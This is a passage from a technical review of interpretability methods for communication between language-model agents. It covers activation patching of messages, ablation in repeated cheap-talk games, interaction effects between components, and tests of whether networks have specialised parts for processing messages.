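$$\rho = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\Delta^{\text{act}}]}{\mathbb{E}[\Delta^{\text{msg}}]},$$

where $\Delta^{\text{msg}}$ is the change in decision score from the reference run to the original run and $\Delta^{\text{act}}$ is the change from the reference run to the replacement run. Averaging first avoids dividing by a tiny effect in a single case, but it also lets errors in different cases cancel.

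One test used 240 questions from 2WikiMultiHopQA, each requiring facts from several Wikipedia articles. Each question came with two candidate messages, and the receiver chose between a correct and an incorrect answer. The experimenters copied activations at the last token before the answer. For the control, they took the change the other candidate message produced at each layer and rescaled it to the same size.

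In Gemma-3-4B, copying the message's own activations changed the score by almost the same amount as the message itself, with a mean error of 0.187. With the other message's activations, the error was 1.280. In Qwen3-4B, the errors were 0.121 and 1.039. When the message had changed the receiver's answer, its own activations reproduced the new answer in 97.8% of cases in Gemma and 96.7% in Qwen, compared with 41.1% and 55.1% for the other message's activations.

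Counting all answers would have made the control look much better. With the other message's activations, Qwen gave the same answer as in the original run 94.2% of the time. But messages changed only about 7% of Qwen's answers, so a replacement that did nothing would have scored about 93%.

The 41% and 55% don't mean that half of a message's effect is generic, because both candidate messages concern the same question and, with only two answers available, will often support the same one. The rescaling may also inflate the control's error by magnifying the change from a message that barely affected the receiver.

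The 97% is less impressive than it looks, because the model computes its answer from the token where the experimenters replaced the activations, and the highest replaced layer is about nine-tenths of the way up the network. By that layer, the token's state contains nearly everything that will affect the answer, as the late-layer results in Llama showed. The comparison with the other message is more informative because it shows that the state at this token reflects the particular message, though it doesn't show which components produced that state.

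### Earlier tokens and swapped roles

A second, harder test used a synthetic task called Correlated-Trap, in which several agents share a passage that supports a wrong answer, while another agent has evidence for the right one. A message can correct the receiver or reinforce a shared error, which Meng and colleagues call an echo chamber. The reference message had shuffled tokens. The experimenters replaced activations only at the fixed tokens between the message and the start of the answer, so later tokens could still attend directly to the shuffled message.

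For the control, the experimenters swapped the agents' roles in a separate run, so the original receiver sent a message to the original sender. They recorded how the original sender's activations changed, rescaled the change, and added it to the original receiver's activations in the reference run. This kept the question, the pair of agents and the size of the change the same.

| Task and model | Changed answers reproduced, message's own activations | Changed answers reproduced, control |
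|---|---|---|
| 2Wiki, Gemma-3-4B | 97.8% | 41.1% (other message) |
| 2Wiki, Qwen3-4B | 96.7% | 55.1% (other message) |
| Correlated-Trap, Gemma-3-4B | 16.4% | 0.2% (swapped roles) |
| Correlated-Trap, Qwen3-4B | 1.3% | 0.3% (swapped roles) |
| Correlated-Trap, Qwen3-8B | 4.9% | 0.0% (swapped roles) |

The message's own activations did better than the control but reproduced few of the answers. On average, they moved the scores in the same direction as the message, while the swapped-role changes moved them in the opposite direction. In Qwen3-4B, the message's own activations moved scores in the message's direction only when the message reinforced an error, not when it corrected one.

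The two agents hold evidence for opposite answers, so a message from the receiver to the sender argues for the opposite answer, which may explain the reversal under swapped roles. The control then resembles the *opposite message* from the comparison of replacements. The result shows that the activations reflect which answer a message supports, but it is weaker evidence that the direction of communication itself matters. In Gemma, when the experimenters averaged the changes over 120 other questions and applied them to new ones, the swapped-role average also pushed scores the same way as the message. For corrections, it did so more strongly than the average from the original roles.

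These results are hard to reconcile with Batra and colleagues' inference that the tokens between a message and the decision pass on most of the message's content. They don't refute it, because the models and prompts differ and the replacement covered only six layers.

### When a replacement preserves the answer

A replacement can reproduce much of a message's effect on the scores and still give a different answer. Meng and colleagues prove that the answer stays the same if, for every pair of answers, the difference between their scores changes from the original run to the replacement run by less than the winning answer's lead over the runner-up in the original run.

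For example, when the noise favoured the right-hand door, the receiver with three hidden units had a score of 1.3 with the message "left" and −4.7 with "right". It went left whenever the score was positive, so the gap between the original score and zero is 1.3. Suppose that copying some activations into the run with "right" gives a score of 0.5. The error is 0.8, and the receiver goes left as it did originally. If the score is −0.2 instead, the error is 1.5 and the receiver goes right. An error smaller than the gap is sufficient to preserve the choice but not necessary, since a score of 3 has an error of 1.7 and the receiver still goes left.

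In this case the replacement has to recover more than 78% of the message's effect (4.7 out of 6) to restore the original choice. If the noise favours the left-hand door, the two scores are 4.7 and −1.3, and recovering more than 22% is enough. The same recovery can therefore restore the choice in one round but not in another. This may be why the Correlated-Trap replacements moved scores in the right direction but rarely changed the answer.

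A perfect average recovery doesn't guarantee a single correct choice either. Meng and colleagues give an example with two cases:

| | Score in reference run | Score in original run | Score in replacement run |
|---|---|---|---|
| First case | −2 | −1 | 1 |
| Second case | −2 | 1 | −1 |

The message raises the scores in two cases by 1 and 3, and the replacement raises them by 3 and 1. The average effects are equal, so recovery is 1, but the replacement gives the wrong effect in both cases.

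### Choosing messages by their effect on activations

Meng and colleagues also used activation changes to decide which messages a receiver should get. With two senders, it can get neither message, either one, or both. The receiver reads each combination, and the method compresses the receiver's activations into 64 numbers. It takes the difference between these and the numbers from the run without messages, then multiplies that difference by a similar summary of the senders' activations. A linear scoring function trained on 340 questions ranks the combinations by how likely they are to help.

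On the 2Wiki questions, this selection gave accuracies of 87% to 91% in three models, compared with 83% to 85% when the receiver always got both messages. The method also beat other multi-agent systems on these questions, but its messages in that comparison included the senders' source passages, while the other systems exchanged only responses. A fairer comparison used the same messages and a scoring function that could also use sender and receiver activations, but not specifically the change. With matched settings, the new method was right in 3, 8 and 3 more cases out of 720.

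Better selection shows that the activation changes help predict whether a message will be useful. It doesn't show that the changes affect the receiver's answer, and neither does a successful probe. Only the replacement runs test whether they do.

### Cheap talk over ten rounds

All these tests measure effects on only one answer. In a repeated game, both agents read the history of earlier choices before making the next one, so an experimenter also has to test whether a change inside the receiver alters later play.

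Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, had pairs of language models play ten-round games of Prisoner's Dilemma, Snowdrift, Stag Hunt or Harmony. In each round, both agents chose A or B. In half the games, they first exchanged one short sentence each. Economists call such messages *cheap talk* because sending them doesn't directly change the payoffs or commit the sender to a choice. The study used four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and six descriptions of the setting, such as business or friendship, across 19,200 games.

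The outcome was *switching*, the share of rounds in which an agent changed its action from the round before. Messages lowered it from 63.8% to 18.9% on average. Across the 96 combinations of model, game and setting, switching fell significantly in 71 and rose in 5. Two models, Qwen and Granite, account for most of the average fall. Without messages, both mostly alternated between A and B, and 91.5% of Qwen's agents switched at every opportunity. The experimenters never swapped the labels or their order, so the alternation may partly be a tendency to avoid repeating the last letter.

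To find out what the latest message contributed, they replayed recorded games and changed only the text shown just before a choice. If $p_t$ is the probability of choosing A in round $t$, the expected switching between two rounds is

$$E_t = p_t(1-p_{t+1}) + (1-p_t)p_{t+1}.$$

The first three rows below give the fall in expected switching compared with no message, in percentage points. The last row gives the fall in actual switching when agents could send messages throughout the game.

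| | Qwen | Falcon | Gemma | Granite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partner's message | 12.9 | 4.4 | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| Unrelated text, labelled as unrelated | 7.4 | 4.8 | −0.6 | 2.4 |
| Unrelated text, presented as the partner's message | −8.2 | −0.5 | −6.4 | −10.9 |
| Messages throughout the game | 83.2 | 8.3 | 14.5 | 73.5 |

The content of the latest message clearly matters for Qwen, because irrelevant sentences in the same format made its play less steady. Falcon's play became about as steady after a remark that the sky is blue as after a real message. The latest message had almost no effect on Granite, yet messages throughout the game reduced its switching by 73.5 points. Most of that reduction must come from something the replay holds fixed, such as earlier messages and the steadier play that followed them.

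The effect of a message also depended on what the partner had just done. In Gemma, compared with a cooperative message, one announcing selfish intentions raised expected switching by 11.9 points if the partner had last played A and lowered it by 24.3 points if the partner had last played B. Averaging over the two histories would leave a difference of only about 6 points.

### Removing a direction while play continues

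Lorè and colleagues then changed activations inside Qwen and Falcon during the Prisoner's Dilemma. At each of 14 layers, they took the average activation at the last token after a cooperative message and subtracted the average after a selfish one. Scaled to length 1, this difference gives a direction $d$. At every choice of action, they removed the part of the activation $h$ that lay along it:

$$h' = h - (h\cdot d)\,d.$$

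The agents still wrote their messages normally, and each altered choice entered the history for later rounds, as in the continued episodes described for reinforcement-learning agents. The experimenters compared 60 such games per layer with unaltered games started from the same random seeds.

Removing the direction had no significant effect up to layer 18. At layer 22 in Qwen, it raised switching from 6% to 70%, not far from the 85% that Qwen showed in this game without messages. The agent's probabilities still strongly favoured one action in each round, so it had gone back to alternating rather than choosing at random.

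The experiment doesn't establish that the direction carries the message's steadying effect, because it lacks a control for disruption. Lorè and colleagues didn't remove random directions for comparison, and they acknowledge that their result therefore isn't specific to this direction. Another kind of damage might also have made Qwen go back to alternating. *Amnesic probing*, an established method for removing information from a network, includes this control. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) describes the control as a check on whether removing the target information lowers performance more than removing the same amount of random information.

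Removing one direction from a network's activations may not remove the information. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, deleted the direction a probe had used and trained a new probe on what remained. The new probe was as accurate as the old one in every case tested, because the network stored the same information along other directions. A large change in behaviour after such a deletion shows that the network is sensitive to that direction, but the network may need the information even if its behaviour doesn't change.

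Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026) studied the same game with better controls but measured a narrower outcome. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, they set the activation along one direction in Llama-3-8B to a range of fixed values, and the probability of cooperating rose steadily from 0 to 0.925. The probability never rose above 0.51 when they used a second direction, extracted in the same way from new prompts. They measured only the next choice and didn't let the game continue from it.

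### Why a shift in one score may not change the game

Lorè and colleagues also measured the direction's effect on a single choice by adding it to the activations and recording how much the score for A over B shifted. The table shows this shift per unit added, minus the shift caused by a random direction. It also shows how much switching changed when they removed the direction throughout a game. Significant changes in switching are in bold.

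| Layer | Qwen, score shift | Qwen, change in switching (points) | Falcon, score shift | Falcon, change in switching (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 0.099 | 1.6 | 0.030 | −5.0 |
| 20 | 0.098 | **9.9** | 0.035 | **58.1** |
| 22 | 0.209 | **64.0** | 0.028 | **52.0** |
| 24 | 0.162 | **36.5** | 0.025 | **13.3** |
| 26 | 0.130 | −3.4 | 0.023 | **30.6** |
| 28 | 0.121 | 7.6 | 0.022 | 1.9 |

In Qwen, the direction at layer 26 moved the score more than the one at layer 20, but removing the layer 26 direction had no significant effect on play. Part of this mismatch may come from differences between the tests. The score test adds a fixed amount of the direction to prompts without messages, while the play test removes however much of it is present in games with messages. Removing the direction in both tests would give a cleaner comparison.

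Even then, the two results could differ. A small shift rarely changes what the agent does if it already strongly prefers one action. Suppose it chooses A with probability 0.99 in every round, which gives expected switching of 2%. Lowering the score for A by 1 raises switching only to 5%. Lowering it by 9.2 reverses the agent's preference, so it chooses B 99% of the time and switching returns to 2%.

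The effect of changing one move depends on how the agents respond to each other. Suppose both have been playing A until an intervention makes one of them play B in round 3 of a ten-round game. If both then go back to A and stay there, 2 of the two agents' 18 round-to-round transitions are switches. If each agent instead copies its partner's last move, the B passes back and forth between them until the end, and 15 of the transitions are switches.

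An agent that reasons before acting can also reverse a shift before it affects the action. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tracked which move the model gpt-oss-20b preferred as it reasoned through a grid world. Its preference changed six times on average before settling. Editing activations during the reasoning gave them little control over the final move, but inserting reasoning text from a different decision redirected it.

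*Causal Agent Replay* (2026) uses chance variation in outcomes as a baseline. It resamples an action from the unchanged agent, lets the agent make all later decisions again, and repeats this many times. An intervention counts as having an effect only if its outcomes differ from that spread.

Conversely, an input that seems useless for the current decision can determine the outcome. Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee (2026), in *Bridge Evidence*, studied an agent that answers questions by searching Wikipedia over several turns. They deleted one document at a time from what it had read and reran the search from that point. For a question about the party of Hawaii's sixth governor, one passage gave only the governor's name. A fresh reader couldn't answer from it, but the agent needed the name for its next search. Across 23,322 deletions, a document's usefulness to a fresh reader had almost no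 correlation (−0.026) with its effect on the rest of the search, although the fresh-reader scores were too skewed for that figure to be precise.

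## Interacting components and tests of specialisation

When components inside a receiver depend on one another, patching them one at a time can give a misleading ranking.

### Two copies of a message

The two earlier receivers, one that needed both of two units and one that needed only one, also show how a ranking can go wrong. Suppose two components, $h_1$ and $h_2$, both copy a message that is 1 in the original and 0 in the counterfactual. In the first receiver, the score is +2 when both components are on and −2 otherwise. Restoring either component alone then recovers 0% of the message's effect, while removing either alone (giving it the value it has when the message is 0) destroys 100%. In the second receiver, one component is enough for +2, so restoring either alone recovers 100% and removing either alone has no effect.

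Suppose a third component also copies the message and raises the score by 0.4 when it is on. In the version that needs only one of $h_1$ and $h_2$, removing the third component lowers the score from 2.4 to 2, while removing $h_1$ or $h_2$ alone changes nothing. Ranking components by the effect of removing them therefore puts the third first, although $h_1$ and $h_2$ together account for 4 of the message's 4.4 points. In the version that needs both, ranking by restoration also wrongly puts the third component first.

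### The interaction inside the measured effect

Vaidvanathan and colleagues show that the gap between the two directions is an effect in its own right. In the notation used earlier for direct and indirect effects, it is

$$INT = D(m,h(m)) - D(m^*,h(m)) - D(m,h(m^*)) + D(m^*,h(m^*)).$$

This *interaction* is the difference between what the component contributes when the rest of the receiver has processed the original message and what it contributes when the rest has processed the counterfactual one. Rearranging the terms gives

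$$\text{effect of removing} = \text{effect of restoring} + INT.$$

This equation becomes 4 = 0 + 4 for the receiver that needs both components and 0 = 4 − 4 for the receiver that needs either. Vaidvanathan and colleagues call the left-hand side the "natural indirect effect", so their result is that the natural indirect effect includes interactions. The usual practice of ranking components by removing them includes these interactions in every score.

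When the score is a smooth function of the activations, the size of the interaction depends on how far the change of message moves the component's output, how far it moves everything that bypasses the component, and how strongly the score curves between the runs. If any of the three is zero, so is the interaction. A smooth version of the receiver that needs both components, $D = 4h_1h_2 - 2$, shows how quickly the interaction can shrink. Both activations are 1 with the original message, and the rows differ in how far the counterfactual message lowers them.

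| Both activations with the counterfactual message | Total effect | Restoring $h_1$ | Removing $h_1$ | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.76 | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.04 |

Halving the change in both activations divides the interaction by four. In the last row, the interaction is only about 5% of the total effect, and the two directions give nearly the same result.

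GPT-2 small shows a similar pattern. Restoring and removing activations ranked its attention heads almost identically when the prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural. In the task of naming who received the drink, the correlation between the two rankings was 0.919 when the altered prompt swapped the names and 0.509 when it used three unrelated names. Patching is therefore much better suited to replacing "left" with "right" in a short message than to replacing one paragraph of argument with another.

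Benchmarks can make patching look more reliable than it is. Vaidvanathan and colleagues also examined 129 small transformers compiled from hand-written programs, which researchers use to check methods for finding circuits. In 99 of them, every interaction was practically zero, because these networks store each variable separately and mostly add up the results.

### What the rankings miss in GPT-2

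Vaidvanathan and colleagues restored and removed each of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads on 1,000 pairs of prompts from the name task, using unrelated names in the altered prompts.

| Heads | Rank by restoring | Rank by removing |
|---|---|---|
| One of the heads that copy the name to the answer | 1 | 12 |
| Four backup heads that behave like them | 4–12 | 15–128 |
| Nine heads that detect the repeated name or track its position | 19–139 | 2–26 |

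Restoring the first head raised the score by 2.575, but removing it lowered the score by only 0.294. The nine heads in the last row show the opposite pattern. Restoring one of them alone barely changes the score, because the altered prompt contains no repeated name and the later heads that use their information therefore lack the input they need.

Groups of heads also interact. Removing the 26 heads of the known circuit lowered the score by 4.75, but removing all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The other heads help while the circuit is intact, and removing them then lowers the score by 1.44. Once the circuit is gone, they favour the wrong name, and removing them raises the score by 1.08.

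A head's interaction score doesn't identify which other heads it interacts with. Of the four backup heads with negative interactions, three became no more important when the researchers removed the main copying heads, so their negative scores don't show that they duplicate those heads. Another backup head had an interaction close to zero, yet the effect of removing it rose from 0.05 to 0.31 once the main heads were gone.

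Vaidvanathan and colleagues advise against trying to eliminate interactions, because ranking by restoration only replaces one set of omissions with another. They recommend reporting the size and sign of the interactions as a warning that a component's importance depends on the prompt or on other components. Measuring the interactions takes two patched runs per component, one in each direction. Tracing them to particular partners takes many more runs, because 144 heads form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three. They suggest grouping heads by function first, then testing combinations of groups.

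### Components that seem to compensate

Removing a component can also change what later components do. McGrath and colleagues studied this in a 7-billion-parameter language model as it completed factual statements. They measured how much each layer's output directly raised the score of the model's preferred word, and how far that score fell when they replaced the layer's output. For most prompts and layers, the fall was smaller than the direct contribution. It would be expected to be at least as large, because replacing a layer can also disrupt the layers that rely on it.

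In their examples, a later attention layer contributed more after the ablation and partly compensated for the loss. They called this the *Hydra effect*. Late MLPs, which normally lower the preferred word's score, also lowered it less. The model had been trained without dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training and would have been an obvious reason for the model to develop backups.

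*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) describes a backup head in GPT-2 small that already attends to the correct name in the intact model but adds only 0.07 to the score. After the main copying heads are removed, it adds 0.21, while the contribution of a random comparison head stays near zero.

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) offers a simpler explanation than such a head switching on when another fails, which is that it follows the same rule throughout. Suppose one head adds 4 to the score, and a later component always subtracts half of whatever that head adds, leaving 2. Removing the head lowers the score by 2 instead of 4. The later component seems to have supplied the missing 2 points, but it has only stopped subtracting because the head no longer adds anything.

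Ahmad and colleagues call such components *counterweights*. If their explanation is right, a component's response should change linearly with the strength of the ablation. They found this for 68 of 81 downstream directions in four language models that judged factual statements. In the name task, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach also responded linearly, and all seven were counterweights. Some components remain unexplained, so there may be real backups as well.

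The two mechanisms require different checks. In the counterweight example, restoring and removing the head both change the score by 2, so the interaction is zero. To detect the counterweight, an experimenter has to compare the head's direct contribution with the total effect of removing it.

### An action that no single-layer patch changed

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tried to change gpt-oss-20b's moves in a grid world. They made pairs of grids in which either the agent or its goal stood on a different square, so that no move was optimal in both. They then copied residual-stream activations from each run into the other at four places in the text: the whole grid, only the altered squares, the tokens just before the model's reasoning, and the tokens just after it.

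Copying a single layer changed the action in 0 of 456 runs. Copying all layers at once always changed it, at least at the grid's tokens and at the token just before the action. In 144 control runs where the same move was right in both grids, the action never changed, so patching did not simply disrupt the model.

Neither receiver with two copies could produce this result, because each responds to a single change in one direction, but a receiver that follows the majority of three copies could. Restoring or removing one copy doesn't change the majority, because the other two still agree. Both effects are therefore zero, and so is the interaction, even though the copies together determine the choice. Only a test that changes at least two copies would reveal this.

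Arghal and colleagues likewise conclude that the information is spread across layers, but the evidence is weaker than the contrast between "never" and "always" suggests. They tested only layers 7, 15 and 23, so a few neighbouring layers might have been enough. Replacing the activations at every layer for the altered squares also leaves later tokens no information about the old squares. This is almost the same as editing the grid in the prompt, so its success is unsurprising.

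Okcu and colleagues had partial success with a single layer of the same model. They replaced its activations at up to 12 of the last reasoning tokens with those from another decision, which redirected the action in 20.8% of cases at the best layer. Adding one direction associated with the desired action succeeded in only 3.6%, no more than a random direction did. In both studies the activations came from the agent's own task or reasoning, not from another agent's message. For messages too, a null result from a narrow patch doesn't show that the information is unused.

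### When components form a communication subsystem

An experimenter who finds a group of components that carry messages to the receiver's choice still has to test whether they are specialised for communication or whether the receiver uses them for any information it gets. Rita and colleagues describe agents as having separate modules for perceiving, producing messages, understanding them and acting. A designer can build an agent from such modules, but a trained network may not divide its processing that way.

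Activations from a wrong message, the control that Meng and colleagues used, can show that a component reflects one message's content and not another's. To show that it specialises in messages, the experimenter has to compare messages with another source of the same information. In the hallway with two doors, the receiver could learn which door is safe either from the sender's word or from a lamp it sees above the door. The experimenter would adjust the two so that each moves the score by the same amount, then check three things:

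1. Replacing one group of components removes the message's effect but leaves the lamp's.
2. Replacing another group removes the lamp's effect but leaves the message's.
3. Both results hold in other tasks and with other replacement activations.

The first two results together are a *double dissociation*, a standard that neuroscientists use to show that two functions rely on separate parts of the brain. The first result alone isn't enough, because damage to a component that serves both the message and the lamp could also produce it. If the message gives a score of 1 and the lamp gives a score of 3, damage that lowers each score by 2 would make the receiver stop following the message but continue to follow the lamp. Matching the two effects reduces this risk, and the reverse result makes damage to a shared component a much less likely explanation.

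Testing for a double dissociation is informative only for components that could have received both kinds of information. Replacing the outputs of DIAL's separate input networks would give a perfect double dissociation, but only because the designers built each network to receive one kind of input.

The third requirement helps avoid confusing the processing of a message with the processing of its words. In *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026) gave five language models the same kind of sum in digits and in words, and also asked them to spell out expressions without calculating. The circuits for calculation were similar in both notations but differed from those for spelling out. Experimenters could adapt these controls to messages by presenting the word "left" either as the sender's message or as part of the receiver's own observation,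 and by asking the receiver either to act on the message or just to repeat it. A component that matters whenever "left" appears probably processes the word rather than the communication.

Some existing experiments contain parts of this design. In *Flag Game* (2026), each agent sees part of a flag and remembers what other agents have said about it. The experimenters changed the remembered answers while keeping the picture fixed, and included a control in which the answers and picture agreed. This separates social from private evidence at the input but doesn't trace either through the network. Batra and colleagues nearly matched the information across sources by relabelling a peer's response as the receiver's own. The model distinguishes between sources, but it could do so with just a few components that adjust how much weight the same content gets.

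Specialised messages don't imply that the receiver has specialised parts. In *Emergent Compositional Communication for Latent World Properties* (2026), a receiver got information about elasticity from one position in one agent's message and about friction from a different position in a second agent's message. Removing either position lowered the receiver's accuracy by about 15 percentage points, compared with 0.4 to 2.9 for the irrelevant positions. This shows how the agents divided the information between symbols, but not which parts of the receiver processed it.

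### Whole components and single neurons

How specialised a network looks depends heavily on the size of the parts examined. Li and Subramani measured this across six tasks and five language models, using two methods to find the most important parts for each example. They checked how often the same parts recurred within a task. They also compared how much a task was damaged by removing its own circuit and by removing another task's circuit.

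| Measure | Heads and MLPs | Individual neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Median share of an example's circuit found in at least half the examples | 88.6% and 78.4% | 3.9% and 4.5% |
| Extra accuracy lost when removing the task's own circuit | 0.7 and 5.4 points | 29.4 and 26.8 points |

Attention heads and MLPs recurred from example to example, but largely because the model used the same ones across tasks. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to all six circuits, and 14 of these were MLPs. Circuits of neurons were specific to their tasks, but most of their members changed from one example to the next. Features extracted from Gemma-2-2B's activations showed much the same pattern as neurons.

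A study of messages would face the same difficulty. If it patches whole MLPs, it may find that messages and observations share components, even if the two depend on different neurons within those components. If it patches individual neurons, it may find a set that is specific to communication but hardly applies to other messages.

The best evidence for specialisation comes from Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*. They studied 46 tasks in language and in formal, physical and social reasoning, using six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. For each task, they picked the 0.1% of neurons that seemed most important and replaced their activations with those from an altered version of the problem. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9% on tasks from the same domain, but by only 2.5% on tasks from other domains. The pattern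 held in both directions for every domain, and the results were similar when they replaced the activations with zeros or mean values instead.

This comes close to meeting the three requirements, but it concerns kinds of reasoning rather than sources of information. The effect was much weaker for social reasoning, where the losses were 7.9% within the domain and 2.0% outside it. If anything, the result suggests that a message about arithmetic would depend on many of the same neurons as any other arithmetic problem. A model organised by subject matter need not have a separate system for processing messages from other agents.

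### Separate functions without separate neurons

A network can keep two functions apart even if every neuron takes part in both. Go back to the receiver with the score $D = 3m + 1.7n$, where $m$ is the message and $n$ is what the noise suggests. Suppose that it has no unit for either one, but instead has

$$u_1 = m + n, \qquad u_2 = m - n, \qquad D = 2.35u_1 + 0.65u_2.$$

The score is the same as before. Setting $u_1$ to zero leaves $0.65m - 0.65n$, which weakens the message's influence and reverses the noise's. Setting $u_2$ to zero leaves $2.35m + 2.35n$, which also changes both influences. By this test, the receiver has no specialised parts.

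But the sum of the two units depends only on the message, and their difference depends only on the noise. Removing the sum direction leaves exactly $1.7n$, and removing the difference direction leaves $3m$. The receiver therefore has a perfect double dissociation between two *subspaces*, or sets of directions, but not between its units.

Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) found something similar in recurrent networks trained on 11 tasks (*Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*). They compared two tasks with little in common: responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and reporting which of two stimuli was stronger. Their index of double dissociation is high when removing each task's part of the network harms that task and spares the other. They tested networks with two activation functions, softplus and tanh.

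| How the network was divided | Softplus network | Tanh network |
|---|---|---|
| Separate units | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Perpendicular subspaces | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Subspaces at any angle, within limits | 0.70 | 0.47 |

Searching for a better way to assign the tanh network's units to the two tasks raised the index only to 0.08. An experimenter who removed units would therefore have concluded that the network was not modular, even though subspaces separated the tasks fairly well.

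More flexible methods have more chances to find a separation, so the search itself could account for part of the improvement. Saha and colleagues reduced this risk by testing the subspaces on new data. They also found subspaces for content and style in image models and for grammar and meaning in language models, but in those models they measured whether similar images or sentences lay close together in each subspace. They did not measure whether removing a subspace harmed one ability and spared another, so these results, like a successful probe, show how the network arranges information but not how it uses that information.

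### The case for shared processing

There are also reasons to expect agents to have no separate system for communication. Li and Subramani suggest that the overlap they found may be useful, because a model that can apply the same operations to many tasks may generalise better. For instance, finding and copying a relevant fact involves much the same operations whether the fact comes from a peer or a document.

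Understanding messages may also share mechanisms with other social abilities. In *On Emergent Social World Models*, Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026) compared reasoning about what others believe or want with understanding what people mean beyond their literal words. Accuracy on the two abilities correlated at 0.68 across 48 language models. Accuracy in reasoning about others' beliefs and wants also predicted accuracy in understanding non-literal meaning better than general language ability did. Correlations between models can't show that the two abilities use the same components, but Tsvilodub and colleagues also located units involved in reasoning about other minds and tested them causally. They describe the combined evidence for shared mechanisms as suggestive.

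Even a single kind of information may be spread across several parts of a model. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) argues this for factual recall, which earlier patching studies had traced mainly to MLPs in the middle layers. If models recall facts this way, they may well process facts from messages similarly.

Specialised and shared processing can also coexist in one receiver. In the recurrent receiver that listened at the doors, one unit stored the message and another combined it with the noises. Replacing the first unit early on would remove only the message's effect, while replacing the second just before the choice would remove the effects of both. Any receiver that weighs a message against its own observation must combine the two before it acts, so it could not process messages separately all the way to the action. Repeating the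 double-dissociation test at successive layers or time steps would show how far the separate processing extends.
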